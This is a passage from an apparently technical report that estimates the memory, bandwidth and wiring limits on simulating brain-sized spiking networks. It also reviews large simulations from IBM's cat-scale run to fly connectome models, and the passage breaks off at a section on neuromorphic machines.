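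The classifier did almost as well with spike timing alone as with timing and firing rates together, so the timing contained useful information. But clocked circuits supplied the input spikes and recorded the output in steps of 10 nanoseconds. Everything the classifier learned from therefore fits in a table of 1,024 time steps by 196 neurons, with a 1 or a 0 in each cell. The network ran at 200,000 times real time, so each step corresponds to 2 milliseconds of the original speech, which is coarser than TrueNorth's step. Continuous timing inside the network may have helped produce that table. Finding out would require running the same network with discrete steps and comparing the scores, a test Oliveira Gomes and Rontani don't report.

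How fine would the steps have to be to keep the information in a spike's timing? If a spike can fall anywhere in a tenth of a second, steps of a millisecond distinguish 100 possible times, or about 6.6 bits. Steps of a microsecond distinguish 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. The extra 10 bits are useful only if the neuron can reproduce its timing that precisely. Suppose its spike times vary randomly with a standard deviation of σ, and a machine rounds them to the nearest multiple of δ. The total spread is then about

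√(σ² + δ²/12).

If the step is as long as the random variation (δ = σ), rounding increases the spread by only about 4%. If the step is a tenth as long, the increase is about 0.04%. So if a neuron's spikes vary by a millisecond, rounding their times to steps of a tenth of a millisecond adds almost nothing to the spread.

Hearing needs finer timing than a chip with one-millisecond steps can provide. People can tell where a sound comes from when it reaches one ear only about 10 microseconds before the other, so a cautious designer might record spikes to the nearest microsecond. A processor with a one-gigahertz clock ticks a thousand times in a microsecond. It doesn't have to update every neuron on every tick, because it can store a time with each spike and do work only when a spike arrives. A 40-bit timestamp can count microseconds for more than twelve days.

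Oliveira Gomes and Rontani make the stronger claim that clockless circuits can behave in ways that discrete machines can't. Their example is chaos, in which small errors grow quickly. Strictly speaking, they are right, because a deterministic machine with a finite number of states must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever, which a chaotic system never does. But a machine with only 64 bits of state, taking a billion steps a second, could run for 585 years before repeating.

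Chaos also makes very fine timing hard to use. If errors double every 10 milliseconds, a one-microsecond error grows to a millisecond in about 100 milliseconds. A digital simulation would soon get the exact spike times wrong, but two runs of the same clockless chip would also drift apart, because the electrical noise that limits the use of very fine voltages would make the runs start slightly differently.

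## What limits do wiring and bandwidth set on simulating neural networks?

A machine that simulates a brain has to store the synapses and carry spikes between its parts, whether or not it has a clock. For a rough estimate of the hardware this takes, suppose the network has 8.6 × 10^10 neurons, about as many as a human brain, and 10^14 synapses. Suppose also that each neuron fires once a second on average and each synapse takes up 4 bytes.

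### Storage and memory bandwidth

At 4 bytes each, 10^14 synapses take up 400 terabytes. A GPU or similar accelerator chip might have 192 GB of memory, so the network would need about 2,100 of them. Each would hold 41 million neurons and 48 billion synapses. Identifying one of 41 million neurons takes 26 bits, which leaves 6 of a synapse's 32 bits to store its strength.

Existing simulators use more memory than this. In the main test in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025), each 64 GB GPU held 2.53 billion synapses, which allows up to 25 bytes per synapse. At 25 bytes, the network would need about 13,000 accelerators instead of 2,100.

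If each neuron fires once a second, the network's 10^14 synapses each deliver one spike a second. A program that reads a synapse only when a spike arrives reads 400 TB a second, or 0.19 TB a second on each accelerator. An H100 can read its memory about 17 times as fast. A simpler program that reads every synapse once a millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, would have to read 400,000 TB a second. On chips with the H100's bandwidth, it would run nearly 60 times slower than a brain.

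A simulator can also avoid storing most of its synapses by regenerating them when they are needed. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. A random-number generator sets the strength and destination of each synapse. When a neuron fires, the program can rerun the generator from the same starting value to get the same synapses back. In a test on part of the model, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8% of the original.

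The method works only because the synapses never change. Learning gives a synapse a strength that depends on its history, which a random-number generator cannot reproduce. A machine that learns therefore has to store its synapses and write to them. If every synaptic event changed the strength slightly, memory traffic would double to 800 TB a second.

### Sending spikes as addresses

A brain has a fibre for each neuron's output, with branches to all its targets. Computers and neuromorphic chips usually send many neurons' signals over a few fast, shared links instead. When a neuron fires, the machine sends a short message containing the neuron's address, and the receiving device looks up which of its own neurons that address connects to. Engineers call this address-event representation. An address for one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, so an 8-byte message also has room for the time of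 firing. A link that carries 50 GB a second can deliver 6 billion such messages a second, enough for 6 billion neurons that each fire once a second.

How many messages the network needs depends on its wiring. Each neuron has about 1,160 outgoing synapses. If these lead to neurons chosen at random across D devices, a given device receives none of them with probability (1 − 1/D)^1160, so the expected number of devices that a spike has to reach is

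D × [1 − (1 − 1/D)^1160].

With 2,100 devices, this comes to about 890, or 43% of the machine. Each device therefore receives about 37 billion messages, or 0.29 TB, a second. The whole machine receives about 600 TB a second, more than the traffic between memory and processors.

The network links may be too slow for the simulation to match a brain's speed. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives network speeds for a standard H100 system that work out to 50 GB a second per GPU in each direction. At that rate, the simulation would run about six times slower than a brain.

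Random wiring also wastes memory bandwidth. Each spike that reaches a device has only one or two synapses there, which take up 4 or 8 bytes, but memory chips deliver data in blocks of perhaps 64 bytes. At one block per arriving spike, each device would have to read 2.3 TB a second instead of 0.19. Looking up where the synapses are could double that to 4.7 TB a second, which is more than an H100 can read.

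Real brains have mostly local wiring. Suppose 90% of a neuron's synapses lead to neurons on the same device, and the rest go to random places. A spike then has to reach only about 113 other devices, and each device receives 37 GB a second, which is within the H100's limit of 50 GB a second. The local synapses are also stored together in memory, so the device can read about a thousand of them in a single read.

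A network with 10^15 synapses needs ten times as many devices, but the load on each one stays the same. Every neuron has ten times as many targets, spread over ten times as many devices, so each spike still reaches 43% of them.

| Network and machine | Storage | Devices | Synapse data read, per device | Spikes received, per device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 synapses, random wiring | 400 TB | 2,100 | 190 GB/s | 290 GB/s |
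| 10^15 synapses, random wiring | 4,000 TB | 21,000 | 190 GB/s | 290 GB/s |
| 10^14 synapses, 90% local | 400 TB | 2,100 | 190 GB/s | 37 GB/s |
| 10^14 synapses, random wiring, LineShine | 400 TB | 18,432 | 22 GB/s | 42 GB/s |

The last row uses current hardware, the 18,432 nodes on which Feng and colleagues ran their model. Each node has 64 GB of fast memory, readable at about 8 TB a second, and a network connection of 200 GB a second in each direction. In theory, that is enough to run the network in real time even with random wiring. The larger network's 4,000 TB would not fit in the nodes' fast memory, but it would fit in their slower memory, which is 512 GB per node.

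Real simulations fall well short of these theoretical figures. Golosio and colleagues describe spike communication between nodes as the main bottleneck for networks of simple neurons. Their model of monkey visual cortex had only 4 million neurons, but it ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 older GPUs.

Feng and colleagues attribute part of this to small messages. Theirs averaged 357 bytes, but a network link reaches full speed only with packets of several kilobytes, so sending each message separately would use about 4% of the link's capacity. They bundled messages heading in the same direction and passed them from node to node. Because a spike takes time to travel along a nerve fibre, a message wasn't due for about 75 steps on average, so they could send it early or hold it until the network was less busy. These changes made the whole program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as a version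 using standard communication routines. Even so, the simulation sustained only about 1% of the nodes' peak arithmetic speed, which suggests that faster arithmetic alone would have helped very little.

Their statistics also show how much local wiring reduces communication between processes. The simulation ran as 294,912 separate processes, each with about 290,000 neurons. With random wiring, practically every process would have had to send spikes to every other. With connections based on brain scans, each sent spikes to about 19,000 others on average, or 6% of the total.

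### Cutting the machine in half

A network can have fast links at every device and still be too slow between one half of the machine and the other. Engineers check for this by calculating the bisection bandwidth, which is the total capacity of the links between two equal halves of the machine, divided where that capacity is lowest.

With random wiring, about 445 of a spike's 890 destinations are on the other side of the cut. If the sender makes a separate copy for each one, about 150 TB a second has to cross in each direction. A flat grid of 46 by 46 devices has only 46 links across the middle, so each would have to carry more than 3 TB a second. But if a switch on the far side makes the copies, the spike needs to cross only once, and the traffic falls to 0.34 TB a second in each direction. With copying at every branch, no link has to carry more than all the spikes in the network, which total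 0.69 TB a second. Good routing can therefore remove most of this problem, though each device still has to receive 0.29 TB a second.

Inside a chip, where many signals have wires of their own, geometry is harder to avoid. In 1960 E. F. Rent, an engineer at IBM, noticed a regularity in how many connections a block of circuitry needs to the outside. Rent's rule puts the number at

T = t × g^p,

where g is the number of components in the block, t is the average number of connections per component, and p is usually between about 0.5 and 0.8 for logic circuits. A low p means that most connections stay inside the block.

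Suppose p is 0.75 and a designer makes a block 10,000 times larger. The block then needs 1,000 times as many outside connections. If it is flat, its edge grows only 100-fold, so ten times as many wires cross each millimetre of edge. If it is a solid cube, its surface grows about 460-fold, so the number of wires crossing each square millimetre slightly more than doubles. In general, the number of outside connections grows faster than the edge of a flat block when p is above 1/2, and faster than the surface of a solid one when p is above 2/3.

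This is why a flat chip has less room for wires than a brain. Chips have several layers of wiring above the transistors, but extra layers multiply the room by a fixed amount, while the shortage grows with the size of the circuit. Stacking the circuits themselves helps more, but it makes them harder to cool, because heat from the middle of the stack has to leave through the surface.

Even in three-dimensional brains, wiring takes up a larger share of the volume as brain size increases. The cell bodies and most synapses of the cortex are in its grey matter, and the long-distance fibres are in the white matter beneath. In 2000 the neuroscientists Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski found that, across mammals from shrews to elephants, white matter volume scales roughly as grey matter volume to the power of 1.23. So a cortex with ten times as much grey matter has about 17 times as much white matter.

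Electronic machines make up for their lack of room by sharing wires, since one link can carry the signals of billions of slow nerve fibres. Wiring still makes a large machine more expensive, but Rent's rule doesn't set a size beyond which the machine stops working.

### Moravec's sorting network

In 1976 Moravec worked out what it would take to let any processor in a very large machine send a message to any other. Wiring every pair directly would be impractical, since 2^20 processors, or about a million, make 550 billion pairs. He instead used K. E. Batcher's design for a sorting network built from many small, identical elements. Each element takes two numbers and outputs the smaller at the top and the larger at the bottom.

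Messages can travel through such a network because each one starts with the number of its destination.

1. Every processor sends a message at the same time, and a sorting network puts them in order of destination and then of priority.
2. A merging network adds one dummy message for each destination, ahead of any real messages going there.
3. A row of exchangers swaps the contents of each dummy with those of the real message just behind it, if there is one for the same destination.
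4. A second sorting network sends everything back out in order of processor number. Each processor gets the most urgent message addressed to it, and finds out whether its own message arrived.

To sort N messages, the network needs

N × log₂N × (log₂N + 1)/4

elements. For 2^20 processors that is about 110 million. But the complete design also needs the merging network and a second sorter for twice as many messages, which bring the total to about 370 million, or roughly 360 per processor. The cost per processor grows only as the square of log₂N, so a machine with a thousand times as many processors needs only about three times as many chips for each one.

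Moravec estimated that, at the slower of the two speeds he considered, a message would take 6 microseconds to cross the million-processor network and each processor could send a new one every 1.4 microseconds, or about 7.5 × 10^11 messages a second for the whole machine. He didn't design the machine to carry spikes. If it had to simulate the neural network with 10^14 synapses and random wiring, nearly every synapse of a neuron would be on a different processor, so the machine would have to deliver about 10^14 messages a second. It would run about 130 times slower than a brain, even if its messages were scheduled perfectly, mainly because each message goes to only one processor.

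The count of elements also leaves out the length of the wires between them, which Rent's rule suggests would be a large part of the cost. Still, Moravec's design is good evidence that a machine can have a brain's pattern of connections without its physical wiring. Messages can produce any pattern, and a programmer can change the pattern without changing the hardware.

### Counting edges

Another way to compare brains and computers is by how fast they pass signals around a network. Supercomputer engineers measure this in traversed edges per second (TEPS), using a benchmark in which a machine starts at one point of an enormous random graph and follows every link outwards until it has reached all the points it can. A spike crossing a synapse is a bit like a step along an edge, so AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) estimates the brain's TEPS by counting synaptic events. It multiplies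 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second and gets 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

The best computer on this measure in 2014, Sequoia, scored 2.3 × 10^13, just inside the bottom of that range and about a thirtieth of the top. But AI Impacts put the price of matching a brain at $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, and guessed that it would fall below $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years.

AI Impacts states that the comparison ignores communication inside neurons. It also assumes that busy neurons have no more synapses than quiet ones, and that a spike carries about as much information as a step along an edge. One author guessed that this last assumption changes the result by less than a factor of two. A point in the benchmark graph has about 32 links, whereas a neuron has several thousand. Random graphs are probably harder to traverse than brains because so few of their links are local,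 which would make the computer's score look too low.

A TEPS benchmark can process its edges in any order, but a real-time simulation has to deliver each spike to the receiving neuron on time. So a computer with a brain's TEPS score might still fall behind. Like Moravec's measure of computing power, the score also doesn't distinguish useful signals from random ones.

### Cannell's argument against GPUs

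Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the efficiency of the brain, has argued that GPUs are far slower than a chip built like the cortex could be, because they store data in one flat area and calculate in another. All the data has to cross the edge between the two areas. If the memory becomes 100 times larger, the edge becomes only 10 times longer, so a smaller share of the memory can cross in each clock tick. Around 2011 he estimated that a GPU could reach about 100 bytes out of every billion per tick. A cortex-like chip could use all of its memory at every tick, because each synapse would do its own calculation. He concluded that such a chip could run about a million times faster than GPUs with the same power and area.

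His estimate of the ratio is still about right. A LineShine node reads about 8,000 bytes of its 64 GB of fast memory in a billionth of a second, or 125 bytes out of every billion. At that rate, it can still read all its fast memory in 8 milliseconds, or 125 times a second. Cannell thought that GPUs might simulate a cortex at roughly human speed, so his argument is about how much faster than a person a machine could think, and it gives no reason to believe that a GPU system couldn't be intelligent.

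A program that reads only the active synapses also fetches much less data. In the example, it reads one synapse in a thousand each millisecond. That narrows the gap, though the savings are smaller when the synapses are scattered around memory.

At a million times the speed of a brain, a millisecond of thought lasts a nanosecond. Light travels 30 centimetres in that time, so parts that have to exchange signals within a simulated millisecond must be less than 30 centimetres apart. A brain uses about 20 watts, so a machine equally efficient per spike would use 20 megawatts at that speed, in a space perhaps the size of a cupboard. Cannell accepted that communication would be an obstacle, and expected the best links then available to allow a speed-up of 100 to 1,000 times at most.

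One critic told Cannell that the real problem was topology, because programmers design parallel methods for directly connected networks and then have to run them on machines that use switches. The critic also said that unpublished work had found ways to build connections with many more than three dimensions on ordinary silicon. Cannell's geometric point still holds despite this objection. Switches can imitate any pattern of connections, as Moravec's network does, but the signals still have to cross a physical boundary somewhere, and a high-dimensional pattern doesn't create more room for wires there.

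Another critic questioned whether the brain's efficiency matters. He thought electricity made up less than a tenth of the cost of computing, so the builders of a generally intelligent machine would pay for more of it. Cannell agreed that such a machine could be built even if it used a hundred or a thousand times as much energy as a brain. He expected the first ones to run on GPUs and thought competition would favour brain-like chips later. By the end of the exchange, the two disagreed about little except the timing.

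Cannell also pointed out that separate memory favors running many copies of a network over running one copy very fast. A brain-sized network might need 1,000 GPUs just to hold its weights, but with batching the same GPUs can run many copies at almost no extra cost. The owner can therefore run something like 1,000 minds at human speed, but not one mind at 1,000 times human speed. He thought the copies would be almost as useful for training as the single fast mind. That seems right only when they can learn from separate experiences and pool the results.

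Twelve years after his original estimate, Cannell observed that GPU clusters still couldn't run large brain-like networks at high speed. Engineers had instead chosen transformers, which suited the hardware they had and could be trained on it extremely fast.

### How large can a training run get?

Training a transformer also requires moving a lot of data between chips, which should eventually limit how many can usefully work together. To find that limit, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a training run could get if it had to finish in three months. They measured its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one addition or multiplication.

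Most of the work in simulating a neural network is multiplying grids of numbers, which can be split among GPUs. A piece with sides of length d needs d³ multiplications, but the GPU has to move only about 3d² numbers in and out of memory. Using more GPUs makes each piece smaller. When d halves, the arithmetic falls to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so each GPU spends a larger share of its time moving data. For an H100 working with one-byte numbers, arithmetic and memory traffic take equal time when d is about 900. Traffic between GPUs follows a similar rule.

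On this basis, they estimated that H100s would start to lose efficiency at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, about 100 times the size of the largest run at the time. They expected the industry to reach that size in about three years if runs kept growing at the same rate.

Latency, the minimum time a message or calculation takes however small it is, sets a firmer limit. In their example, a network has 100 blocks, each with two multiplications, and the data must pass through all of them forwards and then backwards, which takes 400 steps in a row. At 9 microseconds a step, one update of the weights takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so at most about 2.2 billion updates fit in three months. If each update uses 4 million tokens, the network can learn from about 9 × 10^15 tokens. At 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb, that is enough for a network of about 4 × 10^14 weights, which takes about 2 × 10^31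 FLOP to train. More GPUs can't raise this limit, because the steps have to happen one after another.

Changes to the training method could raise this limit. If each update used more tokens, the run would need fewer updates. But beyond a size called the critical batch size, extra tokens improve an update very little. Nobody knows exactly how this size grows as networks get better. With a faster growth rate that researchers at the AI company DeepSeek reported, efficiency starts to fall at about 3 × 10^33 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^28. Wider networks with fewer layers would also help, if they learned as well as deeper ones.

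Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress that these estimates are uncertain by a factor of ten or a hundred, because the result depends on the square of quantities that nobody has measured well. They also assumed that GPUs never fail, which makes their limits slightly too high. Money would probably run out before these limits were reached, because a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

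The limits on data movement allow far more computing than a brain does during a human upbringing, at least if one counts synaptic events. At 10^14 synaptic events a second, a brain has about 6 × 10^22 in twenty years. A training run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP has about 300,000 operations for each of them. A synaptic event may be equivalent to more than one operation, perhaps many more, but it would have to be equivalent to hundreds of thousands before data movement prevented a machine from matching those twenty years of computing in three months. So if the learning reading fails on GPUs, bandwidth is unlikely to be the reason.

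### Hard limits and expensive ones

None of these limits makes it impossible to simulate 10^14 synapses. A machine with too little fast memory can use slower memory or even disks, and one with slow links can wait for its messages. But latency does limit how fast the simulation can run. If all the devices have to exchange spikes once per simulated millisecond, and each exchange takes 10 microseconds, the simulation can't run more than 100 times faster than a brain, however many devices it has.

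Too little bandwidth slows a simulation, which can be almost as limiting as making it impossible. With random wiring and links of 50 GB a second, simulating a child's twenty-year upbringing would take 120 years. If the program also read every synapse each millisecond, it would take more than a thousand. Neither simulation could control a robot, which has to respond in real time. But better wiring, faster links and a more efficient program each reduce the delay, and the hardware for all of them already exists.

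Placing memory beside the processors removes the 400 TB a second of synapse data that would otherwise travel between the two. The 600 TB a second of messages remains, because a neuron's targets can't all be next to it. Removing the clock doesn't reduce those messages, since the same number of spikes still has to reach the same number of places.

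## What have the largest brain simulations shown?

Since 2006 several teams have used supercomputers to simulate networks with about as many neurons as the brains of mice, rats and cats, and since 2012 some simulated networks have had about as many as the human brain. The supercomputers all had clocks and kept memory separate from their processors, but that affects only the speed of a faithful simulation. A network that needed only size to become intelligent would therefore become intelligent in simulation too.

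### Four large runs

The four runs compared here all use point neurons, which have no branches. Each neuron is little more than a running total that changes when spikes arrive, leaks away over time and triggers a new spike when it reaches a threshold.

Dharmendra Modha's group at IBM carried out two of the runs. *The Cat is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) describes a network slightly larger than a cat's cortex. *10¹⁴* (Wong, Preissl and colleagues, 2012) describes a much larger one on Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. RIKEN announced a Japanese and German run in *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013), and *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a human-scale network on GPUs.

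| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Computer and memory | Slowdown factor | Source of the wiring | What the network did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM "cat-scale", 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | Dawn, 147,456 processors, 144 TB | 643 if neurons fire once a second | Statistics from cat cortex | Produced waves and rhythms like those in real cortex |
| IBM on Sequoia, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1.57 million cores, 1,500 TB | 1,542 | Map of links between macaque brain regions | Exchanged spikes for half a second |
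| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 82,944 processors, about 1,000 TB | 2,400 | Random | Fired irregularly for a second |
| "Digital brain", 2022 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 | Human brain scans | Produced signals to compare with brain scans |

Whether a network is human-sized depends on what you count. The Sequoia network had about six times as many neurons as a human brain, but only 256 synapses per neuron, where a brain has thousands. It consisted of 2.08 billion small cores, each with a grid of 256 by 256 crossings that were either on or off. The figure of 137 trillion synapses comes from multiplying the number of cores by the number of crossings in each, so it overstates the total by including crossings that were switched off.

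The digital brain had as many neurons as a human brain but only about 560 synapses per neuron. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes a network of the same size, puts the human total at a thousand trillion synapses. By that estimate, the digital brain had less than 5% of the human total. The LineShine model of 2026 has the same number of neurons and about twice as many synapses as the digital brain.

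The slowdown factors are also hard to compare. The K computer updated its neurons every 0.1 milliseconds, ten times as often as Sequoia, and busier networks have more spikes to deliver. A fairer measure is the number of synaptic events a machine gets through in a second of computing, which is roughly

synapses × average firing rate ÷ slowdown factor.

This gives about 14 billion synaptic events per second for IBM's cat-scale run, 20 billion for the K computer, and 5 to 12 trillion for the digital brain. A real brain with 10^14 synapses, each firing once a second, has 100 trillion. So by 2022 a GPU cluster was within a factor of about 20 of a brain on this measure, though its simulated parts were much simpler than real ones.

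IBM's Modha (2009) predicted in *Archives for 2009* that a human-scale simulation might run at nearly real-time speed in 2019. The digital brain came in 2022 and still ran at least 65 times slower than real time. RIKEN's K computer team hoped that computers able to simulate the whole brain would arrive within a decade, which was about right for the size of the simulation.

Senk (2026) reviews a small network model from 2014 that includes every neuron and synapse in the local circuit below a square millimetre of cortex. It became a standard test for neuromorphic hardware, and within a few years machines were running it faster than real time. The model reproduces basic features of brain activity, but running it faster does not give it any new ability.

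### Where the time went

The program that IBM used on Sequoia, called Compass, repeated three stages for every simulated millisecond.

1. It delivered the waiting spikes across the synapses.
2. It updated each neuron and worked out which ones fired.
3. It sent the new spikes to other parts of the machine.

In *Compass* (2012), Preissl, Wong and colleagues measured these stages in a smaller run with 65 billion neurons on 16,384 nodes. Each simulated millisecond took about 0.39 seconds. When they enlarged the network and the machine together, the total time rose only slightly, mostly because communication took longer.

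Much of the delay came from coordination, not from the amount of data. All the spikes sent between processes in one simulated millisecond came to 0.44 GB, or about 27 kilobytes per node, which a single 2 GB-per-second link could carry in 14 microseconds. But before the processes could collect their messages, they all had to take part in a joint operation that determined how many each would receive. The threads within each process then had to take turns receiving them.

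Adding processors therefore brought smaller and smaller gains. A network with 8.2 billion neurons took 324 seconds on one rack of processors, 47 seconds on eight racks and 37 seconds on sixteen. Doubling the racks from eight to sixteen made the machine only 1.3 times as fast, as you would expect from Amdahl's law.

Preissl and colleagues also wrote a version in which a process put spikes directly into another process's memory, without the joint count. On an older machine with 16,384 processors, this version ran a network of about 21 million neurons in real time, while the original took 2.1 times as long. Even so, the real-time network was thousands of times smaller than the one in the headline.

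On the K computer, much of the delay came from memory. *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers* (Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2014) describes simulations in which the largest network had each neuron's roughly 6,000 outgoing connections spread at random over more than 660,000 processor cores, so a given core had less than a 1% chance of holding any of them. The program therefore had to store a separate list for almost every synapse and access an unpredictable place in memory each time a spike arrived.

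They tested the effect by running the same networks with an old and a new version of the program. Both versions had to do the same calculations because the neurons, synapses and spikes were the same. The new version packed its lists more tightly, cut memory use to less than a third on the largest machines, and usually ran faster. They concluded that random memory access had been an important part of the running time, a delay that a faster processor would not have removed.

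Work that didn't depend on the number of spikes, such as updating every neuron and synchronizing the GPUs, also seems to have slowed the digital brain. When its average firing rate rose from about 7 to 30 spikes a second, it had about four times as many spikes to deliver, but its slowdown factor only rose from 65 to 119. This suggests that at the lower rate, such work probably took up most of its time.

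### The dispute over IBM's announcement

IBM's cat-scale run, announced on 18 November 2009, won the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing. Five days after the announcement, Henry Markram, who led the rival Blue Brain project in Switzerland, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer to call it a scam. He said the network was not even close to an ant's brain in complexity (Burt, 2009, *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*).

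Markram's main objection was that simulating a large number of neurons reveals little about a brain if the neurons are wrong. In his letter, posted in full by jbenet (2012), he complained that point neurons leave out the branches and the detailed ion channels (the molecules that let electric charge in and out of the cell). "It is really no big deal to simulate a billion points interacting," he wrote, if you have a big enough computer. He added that existing programs, including NEST, could do the same immediately.

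IBM replied that it had never claimed to have built a cat's brain. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), Modha corrected journalists who called it one and insisted on the term "cat-scale". On his site he wrote that the rat-scale simulation does not sniff cheese and the cat-scale one does not chase the rat. His team had given the network a stimulus in the shape of the IBM logo and watched the activity spread through its layers in a pattern much like that in real brains, but he pointed out that the network was not learning the logo. He said neuroscience could not yet provide a recipe for wiring up a cognitive system, and he hoped the simulator would help to find one.

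Markram was right that the number of neurons in a network does not measure what it can do, and Modha's own account supports him. IBM's networks grew 200-fold between 2006 and 2009, from 8 million neurons to 1.6 billion, and Modha reports no new skill over that period.

But Markram seems to have been wrong about how easy it was. Kunkel and colleagues later had to redesign how NEST stored synapses before it could run a network slightly larger than IBM's on the K computer, and that network filled more than seven times as much memory. This was partly because IBM's network had regular wiring, which let it store a synapse in 16 bytes, while NEST had to support any wiring. Ben Chandler, who worked on MoNETA for a team competing with IBM, also told IEEE Spectrum that he doubted the other programs could handle so many processors. So the prize was reasonable as an award for computing.

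Markram's objection also applies to his own project. In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt published in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung agrees that Blue Brain's neurons were much more realistic than IBM's, with hundreds of electrical compartments each. But nobody knew how the cortex was wired, so Markram's team connected the neurons using a rule that a synapse forms with some probability wherever two fibres touch. Biologists had already found exceptions to this rule. Seung also thinks that neither project had a clear test of success, so neither could show that it was getting closer to a brain.

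Much larger simulations of detailed neurons have since become practical. In 2025 a team that included the Allen Institute simulated a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with about 9 million branched neurons and 26 billion synapses, at roughly 32 times slower than real time. The simulation addresses part of Markram's complaint, but most individual connections still came from statistics, not from a map of one mouse's brain.

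### Small networks with known wiring

If wiring matters more than size, the best animal to simulate is one small enough for biologists to trace every connection. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram for it in 1986. A laptop could easily simulate 302 point neurons, yet Seung wrote that only small parts of the worm's nervous system had been simulated.

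He gives several reasons. The diagram did not show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron. Most of the worm's neurons don't fire spikes, so the usual point-neuron model doesn't fit them, and they are harder to record from than a mouse's. The neurons also fall into about a hundred types, so almost every left-right pair of neurons may need its own model. A bigger computer can't supply any of this information.

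Seung also worried that signalling molecules might drift away from a synapse and affect neurons that have no connection to it. Later experiments support this. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals did not spread as models based on the wiring predicted, and tests on mutant worms showed that signalling outside the synapses was part of the reason.

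Simulations of the fruit fly's brain have been more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model in *Nature* of the adult fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million connections. They based it on a wiring map that other researchers had traced from electron-microscope images. Every neuron in the model followed the same simple rules. The strength of a connection depended on how many synapses the map showed between the two neurons, and its sign depended on which chemical the sending neuron probably released. The team had to adjust one number by hand, the effect of a single synapse.

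The team then activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and looked at which others fired. The model predicted which neurons respond to taste and which the fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons would trigger the motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart, and the team tested this by using light to activate the same neurons in living flies. Most of the predictions were right. The model also identified a small circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae.

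The map worked much better for the fly partly because the researchers had an estimate of each connection's sign and a neuron model that fits reasonably well, both of which Seung said were missing for the worm. They also chose short pathways from a sense organ to a muscle, where the wiring probably matters most.

The model's neurons are silent until activated, so it can't show what happens when one neuron quietens another that is normally active. It also has no hormones or hunger, ignores direct electrical connections between neurons, and doesn't learn. It predicts only parts of two reflex-like behaviours.

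Learning can fill in some of the missing information. Also in 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of part of the fly's visual system from its wiring map, then estimated the unknown properties of its neurons and synapses by training the model to detect motion. The trained model's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, although the training had not used those measurements. So a wiring map was much more informative when the researchers also knew what the circuit was for.

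Giving a brain model a simulated body makes it look more lifelike but can also make it harder to judge. In 2025 researchers at Janelia and Google DeepMind published a physically realistic simulated fly that walks and flies without needing a map of the fly's brain. It is controlled by artificial neural networks trained to imitate real flies. A claim to have put a fly's brain into a virtual body therefore needs evidence that the brain model, and not a separately trained controller, produces the movement. One good test would be to shuffle the brain model's connections at random. If the fly walked just as well afterwards, the model's specific wiring could not explain its walking.

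### What the runs imply for the three readings

The Sequoia run is the most relevant to the strong reading because it simulated the cores of IBM's TrueNorth chip, which work in parallel, keep their synapses beside their neurons and use a clock only to mark each millisecond. The run shows that two billion of these cores, if built and wired as they were in the simulation, would have sent each other spikes during their first half-second.

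A defender can fairly say that half a second is too short, and that the Sequoia network had no senses or body. Preissl and colleagues started with a map of 77 macaque brain regions, but they spread the links between regions as widely as they could to strain the computer as much as possible, so the wiring wasn't a serious attempt to copy a monkey's brain. The run therefore counts against the idea that size alone is enough, but less heavily than its 530 billion neurons might suggest.

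The fly model adds to the case against the strong reading. It has about four million times fewer neurons than the Sequoia network, yet it correctly predicts which neurons make a fly feed. The comparison is a little unfair, since IBM wasn't trying to predict any animal's behaviour. Still, the fly model's success depends on knowing which neuron connects to which, and under the strong reading nobody has to plan those connections. IBM's researchers also had to configure a network for the task when they wanted Compass to do something useful, such as recognising characters or steering a robot. They expected large applications to require setting trillions of parameters, and planned to build them from libraries of smaller working parts.

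The simulations provide little evidence on whether such a system could become intelligent by learning. The cat-scale and K computer networks had a learning rule that strengthened or weakened a synapse according to the timing of the spikes on either side of it. But the K computer simulation covered only one second of the network's activity, and the input was random, so there was nothing to learn. Even with useful input, a twenty-year education would have taken 48,000 years at that speed. On the digital brain's GPUs, it would take at least 1,300 years.

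These simulations only slightly weaken the enabling reading, which holds that such hardware would help researchers discover how to build general intelligence. Human-sized simulations have existed since 2012, by a generous count of the Sequoia network's synapses, and they have not yet shown anyone how to wire a mind. But half a second of that network's activity took about 13 minutes to simulate on one of the world's largest computers. Few researchers could get time on such a machine, and those who did could try only a handful of designs.

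## What have neuromorphic machines achieved?

Supercomputers simulated brain-sized networks slowly, partly because the machines weren't designed for it. Neuromorphic machines come closest of any electronic machines to having all three properties, although most still have clocked cores or work in time steps. If those properties were enough for general intelligence, these machines should show the first signs of it.

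### Size and power

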